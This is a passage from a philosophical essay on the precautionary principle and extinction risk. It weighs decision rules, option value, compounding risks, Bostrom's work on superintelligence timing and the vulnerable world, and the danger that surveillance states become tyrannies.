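Shue calls the second condition the "anti-paranoia requirement". Nuclear weapons arguably meet it, since scientists can explain how smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and thousands of warheads are ready to start the fires. The fear that a washing powder might end the world does not meet it, because nobody can describe how that would happen. The requirement is harder to apply to an entirely new technology, because nobody may yet understand its most dangerous effects. But Shue offers his conditions as sufficient for action, not necessary,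 so a technology that fails them may still be dangerous.

The condition about costs is much less precise. Shue concedes that he needs to say more about when a cost is "inordinate". The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols would leave costs out of the principle and consider them when deciding how to carry it out. Shue can't do this, because he wants to state when people are actually required to act. His conditions therefore don't settle the main dispute about the life-saving drug. Ten thousand deaths a year might be too many to accept for removing a tiny danger but acceptable for removing a large one, and a regulator who is not allowed to consider differences in probability above the threshold cannot tell which danger they face.

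Sunstein also defends a principle for catastrophic harm, though he criticizes stronger versions. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he asks regulators to consider even very unlikely catastrophes, and to count the social disruption that may follow the first deaths. He would let them pay for a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than she expects to get back. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it may be reasonable to eliminate the worst outcome if doing so doesn't sacrifice too much or create serious new dangers. These conditions give regulators more discretion than Shue does, and they allow a government that hesitates to give up a valuable technology to claim that it is following the principle.

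### When forbidding a technology could also be fatal

Maximin favoured a ban on the hypothetical technology only because the table left out what the technology might prevent. The philosopher Neil Manson attacked what he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. As Turner and Hartzell explain, his objection resembles a reply to Pascal's argument that people should believe in God to avoid the possibility of hell. Perhaps God punishes those who believe out of caution. In the same way, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Suppose that a plague could arise which only the technology would stop:

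| | Technology safe, no plague | Technology deadly, no plague | Technology safe, plague comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow it** | 10,000 lives saved a year | Everyone dies | Humanity survives, 10,000 lives saved a year |
| **Forbid it** | 10,000 patients die a year | 10,000 patients die a year | Everyone dies |

The worst outcome is now the same in both rows, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. Some decision theorists break such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. That would favour allowing the technology, because if humanity survives, the patients survive too. Minimax regret also favours allowing it, by a margin of 10,000 lives out of eight billion. Neither result is convincing, because neither rule accounts for whether the plague is more likely than the accident.

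A defender of regulation might try to break the tie by arguing that killing people is worse than failing to save them from a plague. Steel rejects this kind of argument because regulation is also a government act. If a ban causes deaths, the government's duty not to harm people counts against the ban, while its duty to protect them from the technology is a duty to help.

### Which dangers are plausible enough

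Manson's objection depends on allowing any possibility to count, and most defenders of precaution don't. David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, for instance that it resembles something that has happened before or fits well with established theory. A new airborne virus clearly qualifies. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if scientists think it will almost certainly never happen.

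It is difficult to decide how much evidence of harm should trigger the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the slightest indication is enough, every activity counts as a threat. If regulators demand strong evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. A fixed threshold also gives small differences in evidence too much weight, because slightly more evidence could move a danger from justifying no action to justifying a ban.

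Randall would match the response to the strength of the evidence and the size of the threat. Weak evidence might justify inspections, while strong evidence might justify a moratorium. He prefers measures that also produce more evidence, and would accept a lower standard of proof for them. This approach is sensible for most dangers, but less helpful when inspectors would find nothing wrong until it was too late.

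Doubts about a model can lower the estimated risk of extinction. Suppose a model gives a pathogen a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but scientists think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the model is sound. If the danger would be negligible on any other model, the overall chance of extinction is about 1 per cent. If the model instead predicted that a disease would kill a thousand people, doubts about it could be a reason for more caution, because the disease might kill more. That reason doesn't apply when the model already predicts everyone's death. Doubts about a reassuring model, however, raise the estimated danger.

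Hans Jonas recommended paying "greater heed" to the "prophecy of doom" than to the "prophecy of bliss". He thought this rule was needed precisely because the distant effects of technology are uncertain. Turner and Hartzell complain that he never explained how much more heed to pay. John Harris and Søren Holm object that people who systematically discount good news will form false beliefs and damage science. A regulator can avoid this by acting on a warning without concluding that it is true, as an airline does when it grounds a plane whose engine may be sound.

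### When both dangers are plausible

If maximin considers only plausible catastrophes, it can ignore far-fetched plagues but must still consider realistic ones. Steel notes that when a technology and a ban on it both carry dangers plausible enough to count, the precautionary principle supports both imposing the ban and rejecting it. He therefore requires consistency, meaning that a precaution is justified only if the version of the principle that supports it doesn't also count against it. Governments should choose the least costly of the precautions that meet this requirement.

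Steel would have a regulator first decide what harm to avoid, then choose the lowest standard of evidence that doesn't lead to a contradiction. If a mere possibility of harm is enough, she must reject both the technology, which might cause a catastrophic accident, and a ban on it, which might allow a plague that only the technology could stop. If she requires some scientific evidence, and there is evidence of an accident but none of such a plague, she can consistently forbid the technology. If there is good evidence for both, a complete ban is not justified, but she might allow research in a sealed laboratory and forbid any release unless the plague arrives. Steel's requirement is an improvement, though it depends on such a compromise being available and on the laboratory staying sealed.

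Where no compromise exists, the obvious rule is to choose whichever option is less likely to end in extinction, even if nobody can quantify either likelihood. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that such rules conflict with basic requirements of rational choice. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's proofs assumed people could compare all the likelihoods and values, which they often can't when they need a precautionary principle. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that similar contradictions arise without those assumptions.

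His first result is that a two-part rule for avoiding catastrophe contradicts a principle everyone accepts. Under the rule, people should reject an option if it is more likely than another to lead to catastrophe, but if the two are equally likely to do so, neither is ruled out. The principle is that, other things being equal, an option is worse the more likely it is to lead to a bad outcome. Suppose that two versions of a drug carry the same chance of extinction, but one is much more likely to cure the patients. The principle rules out the less effective version, which the rule allows.

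A regulator can avoid this by using ordinary benefits to break ties, and Stewart acknowledges that supporters of precaution might do so. He also generalises a second result of Peterson's, for a version of the principle without the rule about ties. Peterson assumed, roughly, that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly balances a given loss of ordinary benefits, and Stewart weakens this assumption. Someone who puts survival strictly first will reject any such exchange, but she must then ban the games console because of a one-in-a-trillion danger, which is a lot to accept for the sake of consistency. The formal results therefore give regulators a good reason to give catastrophe heavy weight but not absolute priority over ordinary benefits.

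### Unknown probabilities and dislike of risk

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons why people may concentrate on the worst outcome. Some are averse to ambiguity, so when they can't assign an exact probability, they act as if the probability were unfavourable. Others avoid risk, giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the exact odds. Buchak thinks risk avoidance is the better basis for a precautionary principle.

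If scientists established that the hypothetical technology's chance of causing extinction was exactly one in a million a year, the ambiguity would disappear. Someone averse only to ambiguity would then allow the technology, because the 10,000 lives it saved would outnumber the 8,000 expected deaths. Many supporters of precaution would still object, so unknown probabilities can't be their only concern.

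Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, explains how a cautious person might make this calculation. Instead of weighting the better outcome by its probability, she might weight it by the square of that probability and give the remaining weight to the worse outcome. A 0.999999 chance of survival then gets a weight of about 0.999998, which leaves about 0.000002 for extinction:

(0.999998 × 10,000) − (0.000002 × 8,000,000,000) ≈ 10,000 − 16,000 = −6,000

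The cautious regulator would forbid the technology, but she would allow it if it saved 20,000 lives a year. She would count a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as only 0.016 deaths. Unlike someone who follows maximin, she considers every outcome. If she applies her weighting to total deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is about twice as bad as 8,000 scattered deaths that are almost certain to happen. The two are equally bad if she applies it to each person's risk separately, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases.

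Squaring the probability is only an illustration, and Buchak thinks reasonable people can give bad outcomes more or less weight than squaring does. When a policy affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, she thinks governments should assume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could hold. This rule fits a danger to billions of strangers fairly well. Its implications are less clear for a patient whom only the technology could save, because her worst outcome is certain if the state forbids the technology.

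Buchak's method also needs a probability. Suppose scientists can say only that the yearly chance of extinction is between one in ten million and one in 10,000. The cautious regulator counts 1,600 deaths at the lower figure and allows the technology, but counts 1.6 million at the higher figure and forbids it. Risk avoidance explains why extinction should weigh more than its expected deaths, but it doesn't determine which probability she should use. If she chooses the higher one because she cannot rule it out, she is averse to ambiguity as well as risk.

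### What past mistakes show

Steel also makes a historical argument for precaution in a later chapter of his book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He starts from the premise that when people have systematically made one type of serious error, they should look for a way to correct it. He then argues that regulators have often done great harm by delaying and rarely done much harm by acting too soon. His evidence of delay includes cases from *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a European study of hazards that governments were slow to control.

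Steel also examined cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had imposed no regulation. Where they had, it was mostly limited, did little damage and was fairly easy to reverse. One example was an American rule requiring a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. His explanation is that the people who profit from an activity tend to have more information and political influence than those it may harm, especially when the harm is uncertain or far away.

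This explanation applies at least as well to technologies that could cause extinction. Their developers know more about them than anyone else and expect to profit soon, while the danger is uncertain and may be decades away. Doctors who treated sick asbestos workers could warn regulators. If a technology's first serious accident would kill everyone, there would be no earlier victims to alert anyone to the danger, so the pressure to delay regulation may be even greater.

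The record itself is less useful. Historians can count the victims of asbestos but not those of excessive caution, so they probably underestimate the harm caution has done. American nuclear power is also a harder case than saccharin, because critics claim that strict rules led companies to burn more coal. And the early warnings that governments ignored were often based on observed harm, whereas warnings of extinction must be based largely on theory. We can therefore infer little about how often extinction warnings are true from how often regulators were wrong to ignore those earlier warnings.

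The precautions in Steel's examples would also have done little harm if they had proved unnecessary. An unnecessary warning label may lead a few customers to switch to another drink, whereas an unnecessary ten-year moratorium on the hypothetical technology would mean that 100,000 people die for lack of it. The history of delay is therefore a good reason to act on weaker evidence when the precaution is mild or temporary, such as compulsory inspection or a short pause. A regulator needs evidence about the particular technology to justify a ban that could do serious harm.

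## What irreversibility adds to the case

Extinction is permanent, whereas officials can withdraw a warning label that proves unnecessary. This difference seems a good reason to restrain a dangerous technology while its risks are unknown, and the Rio Declaration mentions irreversible damage alongside serious damage. But the argument depends on what "irreversible" means and what waiting would achieve. Anyone making it must also account for patients who die during the wait and whom the technology might have saved, since their deaths are irreversible too.

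### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People may call a loss irreversible because nobody can undo it, because nothing can make up for it, or because it ends all later choice. A loss can be irreversible in one of these senses but not the others. Nobody can unspill a pint of milk, but a new pint makes up for it. Nothing can make up for the death of a child, but her parents still have choices to make. A gambler who loses all his money can't place another bet, though a friend could undo the loss by replacing the money.

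Extinction is irreversible in all three senses. Nobody could bring humanity back or compensate the dead, and nobody would be left to choose anything.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein concludes that irreversibility matters when a step removes valuable flexibility or destroys something that people regard as irreplaceable, such as a species. He is responding to the objection that every act is irreversible in some respect, because time runs in only one direction, so a rule against all irreversible losses would forbid everything. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back, but this loss meets neither of Sunstein's conditions because there will be other afternoons.

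Sunstein adds that precautions can be irreversible too. If a government makes power companies replace their coal plants and the danger turns out to be small, the companies can't get their money back. A regulator therefore has to compare what each choice would make impossible later. Money spent on an unnecessary precaution is gone, but people can still earn more and change the policy, which no one could do after an extinction.

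### The value of waiting to learn

Economists can quantify the value of keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) is the classic analysis. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a wild valley for a dam. If it preserves the valley this year, it can still build the dam next year, but if it builds the dam now, it can't restore the valley later. When the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. Even someone who cares only about expected value should count this benefit.

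The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose that deploying it yields a benefit of 10 if it is safe, which has a probability of 90 per cent, and a loss of 80 if it isn't. Waiting a few years would reduce the benefit by 2 but would reveal whether the technology is safe, so the developer could abandon it if it wasn't. The expected values are:

- Deploy now: (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 80) = 1
- Wait, then deploy only if safe: (0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 0) = 7.2

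Deploying now is better than never deploying, which is worth 0, but waiting is much better than either. Waiting would remain the best choice until it reduced the benefit by almost nine of its ten units.

The result changes if people can stop the harm or if they learn nothing by waiting:

| | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can stop the harm, and waiting reveals the truth** | 1 | 7.2 |
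| **People can stop the harm at a loss of 5, and waiting reveals the truth** | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| **Nobody can stop the harm, and waiting teaches nothing** | 1 | −0.8 |
| **Waiting teaches nothing, but engineers use the time to build a safeguard that limits the loss to 5** | 1 | 6.7 |

In the second row, the developer should deploy the technology and withdraw it if it does damage. In the third, the developer waits, learns nothing, and then deploys, so the wait only reduces the benefit. Irreversibility therefore supports delay only where delay brings knowledge or safeguards.

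Waiting can be worthwhile even if the knowledge it brings is imperfect. If a test passed every safe technology but caught only half of the dangerous ones, waiting would be worth 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, still better than deploying now. In this example, the test needs to catch only about a quarter of dangerous technologies to justify the wait.

A government can learn about a new sweetener by letting people eat it, but it can't release a technology to find out whether it would kill everyone. Officials would learn nothing during a moratorium that also stopped laboratory tests, computer models and work on containment. A regulator who relies on option value should therefore restrict release and allow as much research as is safe, but this is difficult when the research itself is the danger.

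### Small risks that accumulate

Some technologies create a danger once, when somebody first uses them, while others create one every year. A small yearly risk can become a large one because people have to survive it again and again. If the chance of extinction is p each year, and surviving one year doesn't make the next any safer, the chance of extinction within n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 0.1 per cent a year compounds to about 9.5 per cent over a century, and a risk of 1 per cent a year to about 63 per cent.

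A regulator who renews a licence every year may overlook how the risk accumulates, because each renewal adds only a little. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a century, the regulator would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.01 per cent. That limit would have to cover all such technologies together, since ten that each carry a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent create a combined risk of about 1 per cent a year.

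If the annual risk of extinction starts at 1 per cent and safety work halves it every year, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent, however long people use the technology. Early risks may therefore be tolerable if there is good reason to expect them to fall quickly.

A dangerous technology might also end a continuing risk from something else. Suppose other threats create a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, and a new technology would remove them all but carries a one-off extinction risk of 5 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving the century would be 95 per cent with the technology and about 90.5 per cent without it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, examines this trade-off for highly capable AI and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. In his model, people should keep waiting as long as another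 year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk from other threats. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, a year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Some gambles are therefore rational in the model, but long delays are better while safety work is going well.

### The argument from ruin

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that cost-benefit analysis is a mistake when everyone's survival is at stake, and that ruin needs its own rule. By ruin they mean a loss from which a system can never recover, as when a gambler has nothing left to bet. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis where harm is local and limited. Where harm could spread through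 a whole system and destroy it, they would forbid the activity unless its developers could show with near-certainty that it was safe.

Part of their argument is that if it is reasonable to take a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin today, it seems just as reasonable to take another tomorrow, but someone who keeps doing this will eventually be ruined. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, a short defence of the argument, compares this to jumping off a two-storey building, which a person may survive once but not indefinitely. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

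Repeated risks make extinction certain only if people keep taking them and the risks don't shrink fast enough. A government could allow one dangerous experiment and refuse the next, even if both looked equally reasonable on their own, because the first had used up the total risk it was willing to accept. Repetition is therefore a good argument for limiting total risk, but it doesn't justify banning every single risk.

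Another argument is that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever. Any nonzero chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so no finite benefit could outweigh even the smallest chance of ruin. But humanity would not have lasted forever anyway. If extinction today prevents a billion years of human life, the loss is enormous but finite, and a finite benefit can outweigh a small enough chance of it.

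Infinite losses would also make the rule useless whenever a ban carried its own small chance of ruin, because both choices would then have an infinite expected loss and a regulator couldn't tell which was worse. Maximin has the same problem. The statistician Gelman (2015) was generally sympathetic to Taleb's view, but readers of his blog objected that benefits might be unbounded too and that inaction has its own dangers.

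In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read answers a similar charge, that precaution would paralyse people. Read argues that someone who never leaves home for fear of traffic is not being cautious, because lack of exercise is also dangerous, so people have to ask what is precautionary on balance. This is sensible, but it means comparing the dangers on both sides, and the claim that ruin is infinitely bad can't help with that. Read denies that the comparison has to be a calculation, and thinks people must rely largely on judgement, rules of thumb and their values.

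Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to dangers that could spread worldwide. They think harm from nuclear energy is comparatively limited, but they would severely restrict genetically modified crops. The Parrott Lab, a plant genetics laboratory at the University of Georgia, objects that the disaster they have in mind ignores biological realities. A modified crop would have to become so desirable that farmers planted it all over the world, and a new disease would then have to destroy it and starve everyone. Mathematics alone can show at most that an accident would be irreversible, not that it could happen. A regulator who wants to restrict a modified crop needs evidence from biologists that it could spread and fail in this way.

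### People who die while others wait

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If the hypothetical technology that would save 10,000 lives a year is a drug, delaying it two years for more tests means 20,000 patients die. Nobody can undo those deaths or compensate the patients, who also lose all future choices. Their deaths differ from extinction only in that other people survive and can still change the policy.

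These deaths should be counted against waiting. Delaying a technology for tests that could reveal a serious danger of extinction would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, but a delay that produced no new information would lead to 20,000 deaths with no benefit.

Bostrom's earlier work held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines how delaying AI that could cure ageing and disease would affect people now alive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a slower death without it. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon but can't wait indefinitely.

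In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence adds. If it added only 20, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

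Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. Applying his formula to a technology with an initial 50 per cent chance of killing everyone gives these results:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Immediately | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | After about 9 years | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | After about 4 years | 3 per cent |
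| 90 per cent | After less than 2 years | 1 per cent |

People should launch early when safety improves very slowly, because they gain too little by waiting, and also when it improves very quickly, because the work is soon finished. They should wait longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. This agrees with the dam example, where the value of waiting depended on what people learned.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which would be about 200 million deaths in the first year. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the population. In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of disaster by roughly two percentage points. With the actual death rate, a cut of less than one point would be enough, at least for the first few years. Someone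 who cared only about humanity's survival would instead use Binder's test, under which a cut of 0.1 points justifies waiting another year.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient agrees to surgery, but the developers of superintelligence would put everyone at risk without their agreement. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of universal death in return for a thousand years of life. This is a guess, but Bostrom's figures don't refute it, because people can rationally refuse the gamble even if it would raise the average lifespan.

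Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. A healthy child has much more to lose from an early launch than someone with a year to live. He argues that giving more weight to the interests of the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor gain most from it. But a surgeon may not operate on a healthy child without permission, even if an old man in the next bed needs the result. The old man can reply that he never agreed to the delay that will kill him. His claim is serious, but he is asking others to accept a danger, whereas the child is asking only to be left alone.

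Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Bostrom does so deliberately and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The reply was that looking only at existing people may be one part of a more plausible view. The paper establishes that irreversible losses from delay can be very large, but anyone who also counts future people, as Bostrom used to, will think those losses justify far less risk.

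### Bans that are hard to lift

A temporary ban may also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom fears that a moratorium on AI could become a "permaban". When the date for lifting the ban arrives, the danger is close and the benefits are further off, so officials postpone the decision, and they may do the same next time. This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent, because people who are neither old nor ill may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by the time they are old, a younger generation is making the decision.

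Lifting a ban can be dangerous as well, and it would not restore the situation that existed before the ban. Bostrom points out that if a moratorium stopped AI development but computers kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap once it ended, leaving people little time to adapt. By then, researchers may also have moved to countries with weaker rules, and safety experts may have found other work.

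Still, a ban that is hard to lift is much less final than extinction. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban fourteen years later, even though amending the constitution is very difficult. Repealing a mistaken ban would not bring back the people who died because of it, but the survivors could argue against it and eventually win. A permanent tyranny that used the ban to hold on to power could prevent them from doing so, so whether a ban can be reversed depends partly on who enforces it.

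### When temporary restraint answers both worries

A temporary limit can protect people from a catastrophe without permanently banning a technology. In 1974, biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the resulting bacteria might spread disease. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safeguards, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Most of the research then resumed. The halt was short and produced a safeguard that scientists could test. It was also easier to organise than a modern moratorium would be, because few laboratories did such work and little money depended on it.

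A regulator who wants similar results should say in advance what would end the restriction. For an engineered bacterium, the condition might be that it dies within an hour outside its sealed container in repeated tests. This makes it harder for officials to keep postponing approval and for a company to demand permission merely because time has passed. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from a version of his model with safety tests, where the best policy is to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

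Bostrom expects AI safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so he thinks a pause of months or a few years just before full deployment would be worth more than an earlier one. This argument works well for technologies that people can build and study safely before releasing them. It fails for a self-copying organism that might escape while scientists were studying it, and for any machine that its makers could not contain, so restraint on these has to come before anyone builds them.

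Officials who set a temporary limit on a technology also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on whether to renew it. If the limit lapses automatically, a deadlocked parliament could release a technology that scientists still consider deadly, while automatic renewal could keep a safe cure from patients for decades. Because only the first mistake could cause human extinction, a limit on a serious extinction risk should continue by default. To guard against the second, officials should have to publish their findings regularly, and developers should be able to challenge the limit before an independent body.

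Sometimes years of work will bring neither new knowledge nor better safeguards. Waiting longer then has no option value, and the regulator must decide whether the remaining danger is worth accepting. In the earlier example, deploying had an expected value of 1, so the regulator should allow it. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 80, the expected value would be −91, and a permanent ban would be justified. But that ban would rest on the size and probability of the harm, or on the rights of the people in danger, rather than on the hope of learning more.

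## Whether preventing extinction requires dangerous powers

Unlike a law against murder, a permanent ban on a technology that could kill everyone works only if nobody breaks it, because humanity might not survive a single breach. Enforcing such a ban might require powers that officials could turn against the people they were supposed to protect. If officials used those powers to establish a permanent worldwide tyranny, that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

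### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. People haven't drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

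In his main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. A government might close every physics department and confiscate glass and batteries, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method and some people would hide their materials. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city, out of hatred, for a ransom or just to see what would happen.

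The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
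- People's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology could cause extinction. He considers it an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

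The danger can come from states or whole populations as well as from individuals. A new weapon might give states a strong reason to strike first, or a cheap product might tempt billions of people to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. Police could stop someone with a home-made bomb, but preventing a first strike requires some authority over states.

Bostrom sees little hope in stopping all technological progress or in changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger from individuals by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose the residual contains 100,000 people, and a catastrophe requires anywhere from one to 100,000 of them, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number prevents the catastrophe only if it requires more than 50,000 people, and the chance of that is about 6 per cent.

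That leaves far more effective policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can send the police. The system would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

He describes this system but does not recommend it, and he deliberately gave the "freedom tag" an Orwellian name. He argues that a civilisation would need both intensive surveillance and strong global governance if it wanted a general defence against black balls. He thinks this is one reason to favour them, which people must weigh against dangers he mostly leaves aside. His practical suggestions are milder, beginning with better tracking of dangerous biological materials, background checks in some laboratories and protection for whistleblowers. He would also slow down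 dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as systems for detecting outbreaks.

### Huemer's case for an intrusive state

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, regards a similar argument as the hardest one for libertarians to answer. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) begins by observing that technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can turn nearly all of them to harmful ends. He argues that if this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, and that somebody among eight billion people will want to.

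Suppose that in any year one person in a billion would end humanity if they could. If all eight billion people had the means, the chance that somebody did it within a year would be:

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97 per cent

If only 10,000 specialists had the means, and they were no more destructive than anyone else, the chance would be about 0.001 per cent. Huemer's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many people can use the technology. Licensing can keep that number small as long as the technology requires rare skills or equipment.

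Huemer doubts that restrictions on particular technologies will be enough, because nobody can foresee every dangerous one. He also doubts that defences will be enough, because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The remaining option on Huemer's list is to monitor everyone closely at all times, especially government officials.

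He only partly endorses this conclusion. He says his title exaggerates and that he is defending a "pretty intrusive" state, not concentration camps, censorship or the abolition of private property. He also leaves a blank on his list and asks readers to fill it in with a better alternative.

His extrapolation is open to doubt. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and atomic bombs are still far beyond the means of a private citizen. Huemer's objection to targeted restrictions also counts against surveillance, because an officer watching a video may not recognise a dangerous activity if nobody can foresee which activities are dangerous.

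### How the powers could increase the danger

Governments have killed far more people than private criminals have. *Stable totalitarianism* estimates that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century. An opinion article from AIER, a US free-market research institute, calls the state the greatest existential threat and says there is currently no way to regulate the regulators. The death toll is strong evidence about the danger of governments that nobody could restrain, but weaker evidence about those that answer to courts and voters. However, worldwide surveillance would make courts and voters easier to intimidate.

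*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a world government sincerely trying to prevent catastrophe would be dangerous. It could do its job only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might help its opponents. It would also want weapons that nobody else had. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm. A reader objected that the essay exaggerated Bostrom's proposal. Its author admitted some careless wording but maintained that surveillance helps only if a government uses it to stop the disaster and does no greater harm afterwards.

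The essay argues for rapid progress, so that people discover vaccines or better protective equipment in time to counter new dangers. But a terrorist has to release a virus only once, while a government has to get masks and vaccines to billions of people. Faster progress could also bring the virus sooner.

Repression may even create the people officials are trying to catch. Ćirković proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in a Chinese novel who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel illustrates the idea but isn't evidence of how often repression radicalises people in this way.

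Honest officials would also make mistakes. Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, which makes 8,000 people worldwide. A system that classified 99 per cent of people correctly would flag 7,920 of the plotters, along with about 80 million innocent people, or roughly 10,000 for every plotter. Bostrom imagines that after losing a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Officers could clear most of the innocent people by investigating further, but they would not investigate the 80 plotters the system missed, any one of whom might succeed.

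A world government would also have no competitors. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote *The totalitarian threat* (2008), thinks that how long a totalitarian state lasts depends on whether each leader's successor shares his beliefs. He argued that rival free countries make such successors harder to secure, because a totalitarian state must expose its future leaders to foreign influences or fall behind, and those influences may weaken their commitment (Econlib, 2005). Under a world government, there would be no foreign influences. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within a thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand, though he acknowledged that this involved guesswork (quoted in Econlib, 2008).

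The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people who suffered under a world government couldn't escape by moving to another country. However, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a would-be world tyranny would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate its rivals and suppress internal resistance. These are serious obstacles for a dictator starting from nothing, but a world government with total surveillance, even one built for good reasons, would already have removed most of them.

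### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Suppose that a worldwide surveillance regime would cut the chance of extinction this century from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but add a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. If E is how bad extinction would be and T is how bad the tyranny would be, the regime is justified on expected value when:

0.01 × E > 0.015 × T, which is the same as T < ⅔ × E

The tyranny must therefore be less than two-thirds as bad as extinction. Someone who counts only people now alive may think this condition is easily met, because most people would rather live under a dictator than die. Someone who counts future people has to ask how long the tyranny would last. If it lasted a thousand years out of a possible billion, it would spoil only a millionth of the future, and the condition would be met. If it were permanent and took away 90 per cent of the value of every future life,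 T would be 0.9 × E, and the condition would not be met. Extinction seems so terrible to Bostrom because the future could be enormous, and the same reasoning makes permanent tyranny seem almost as terrible.

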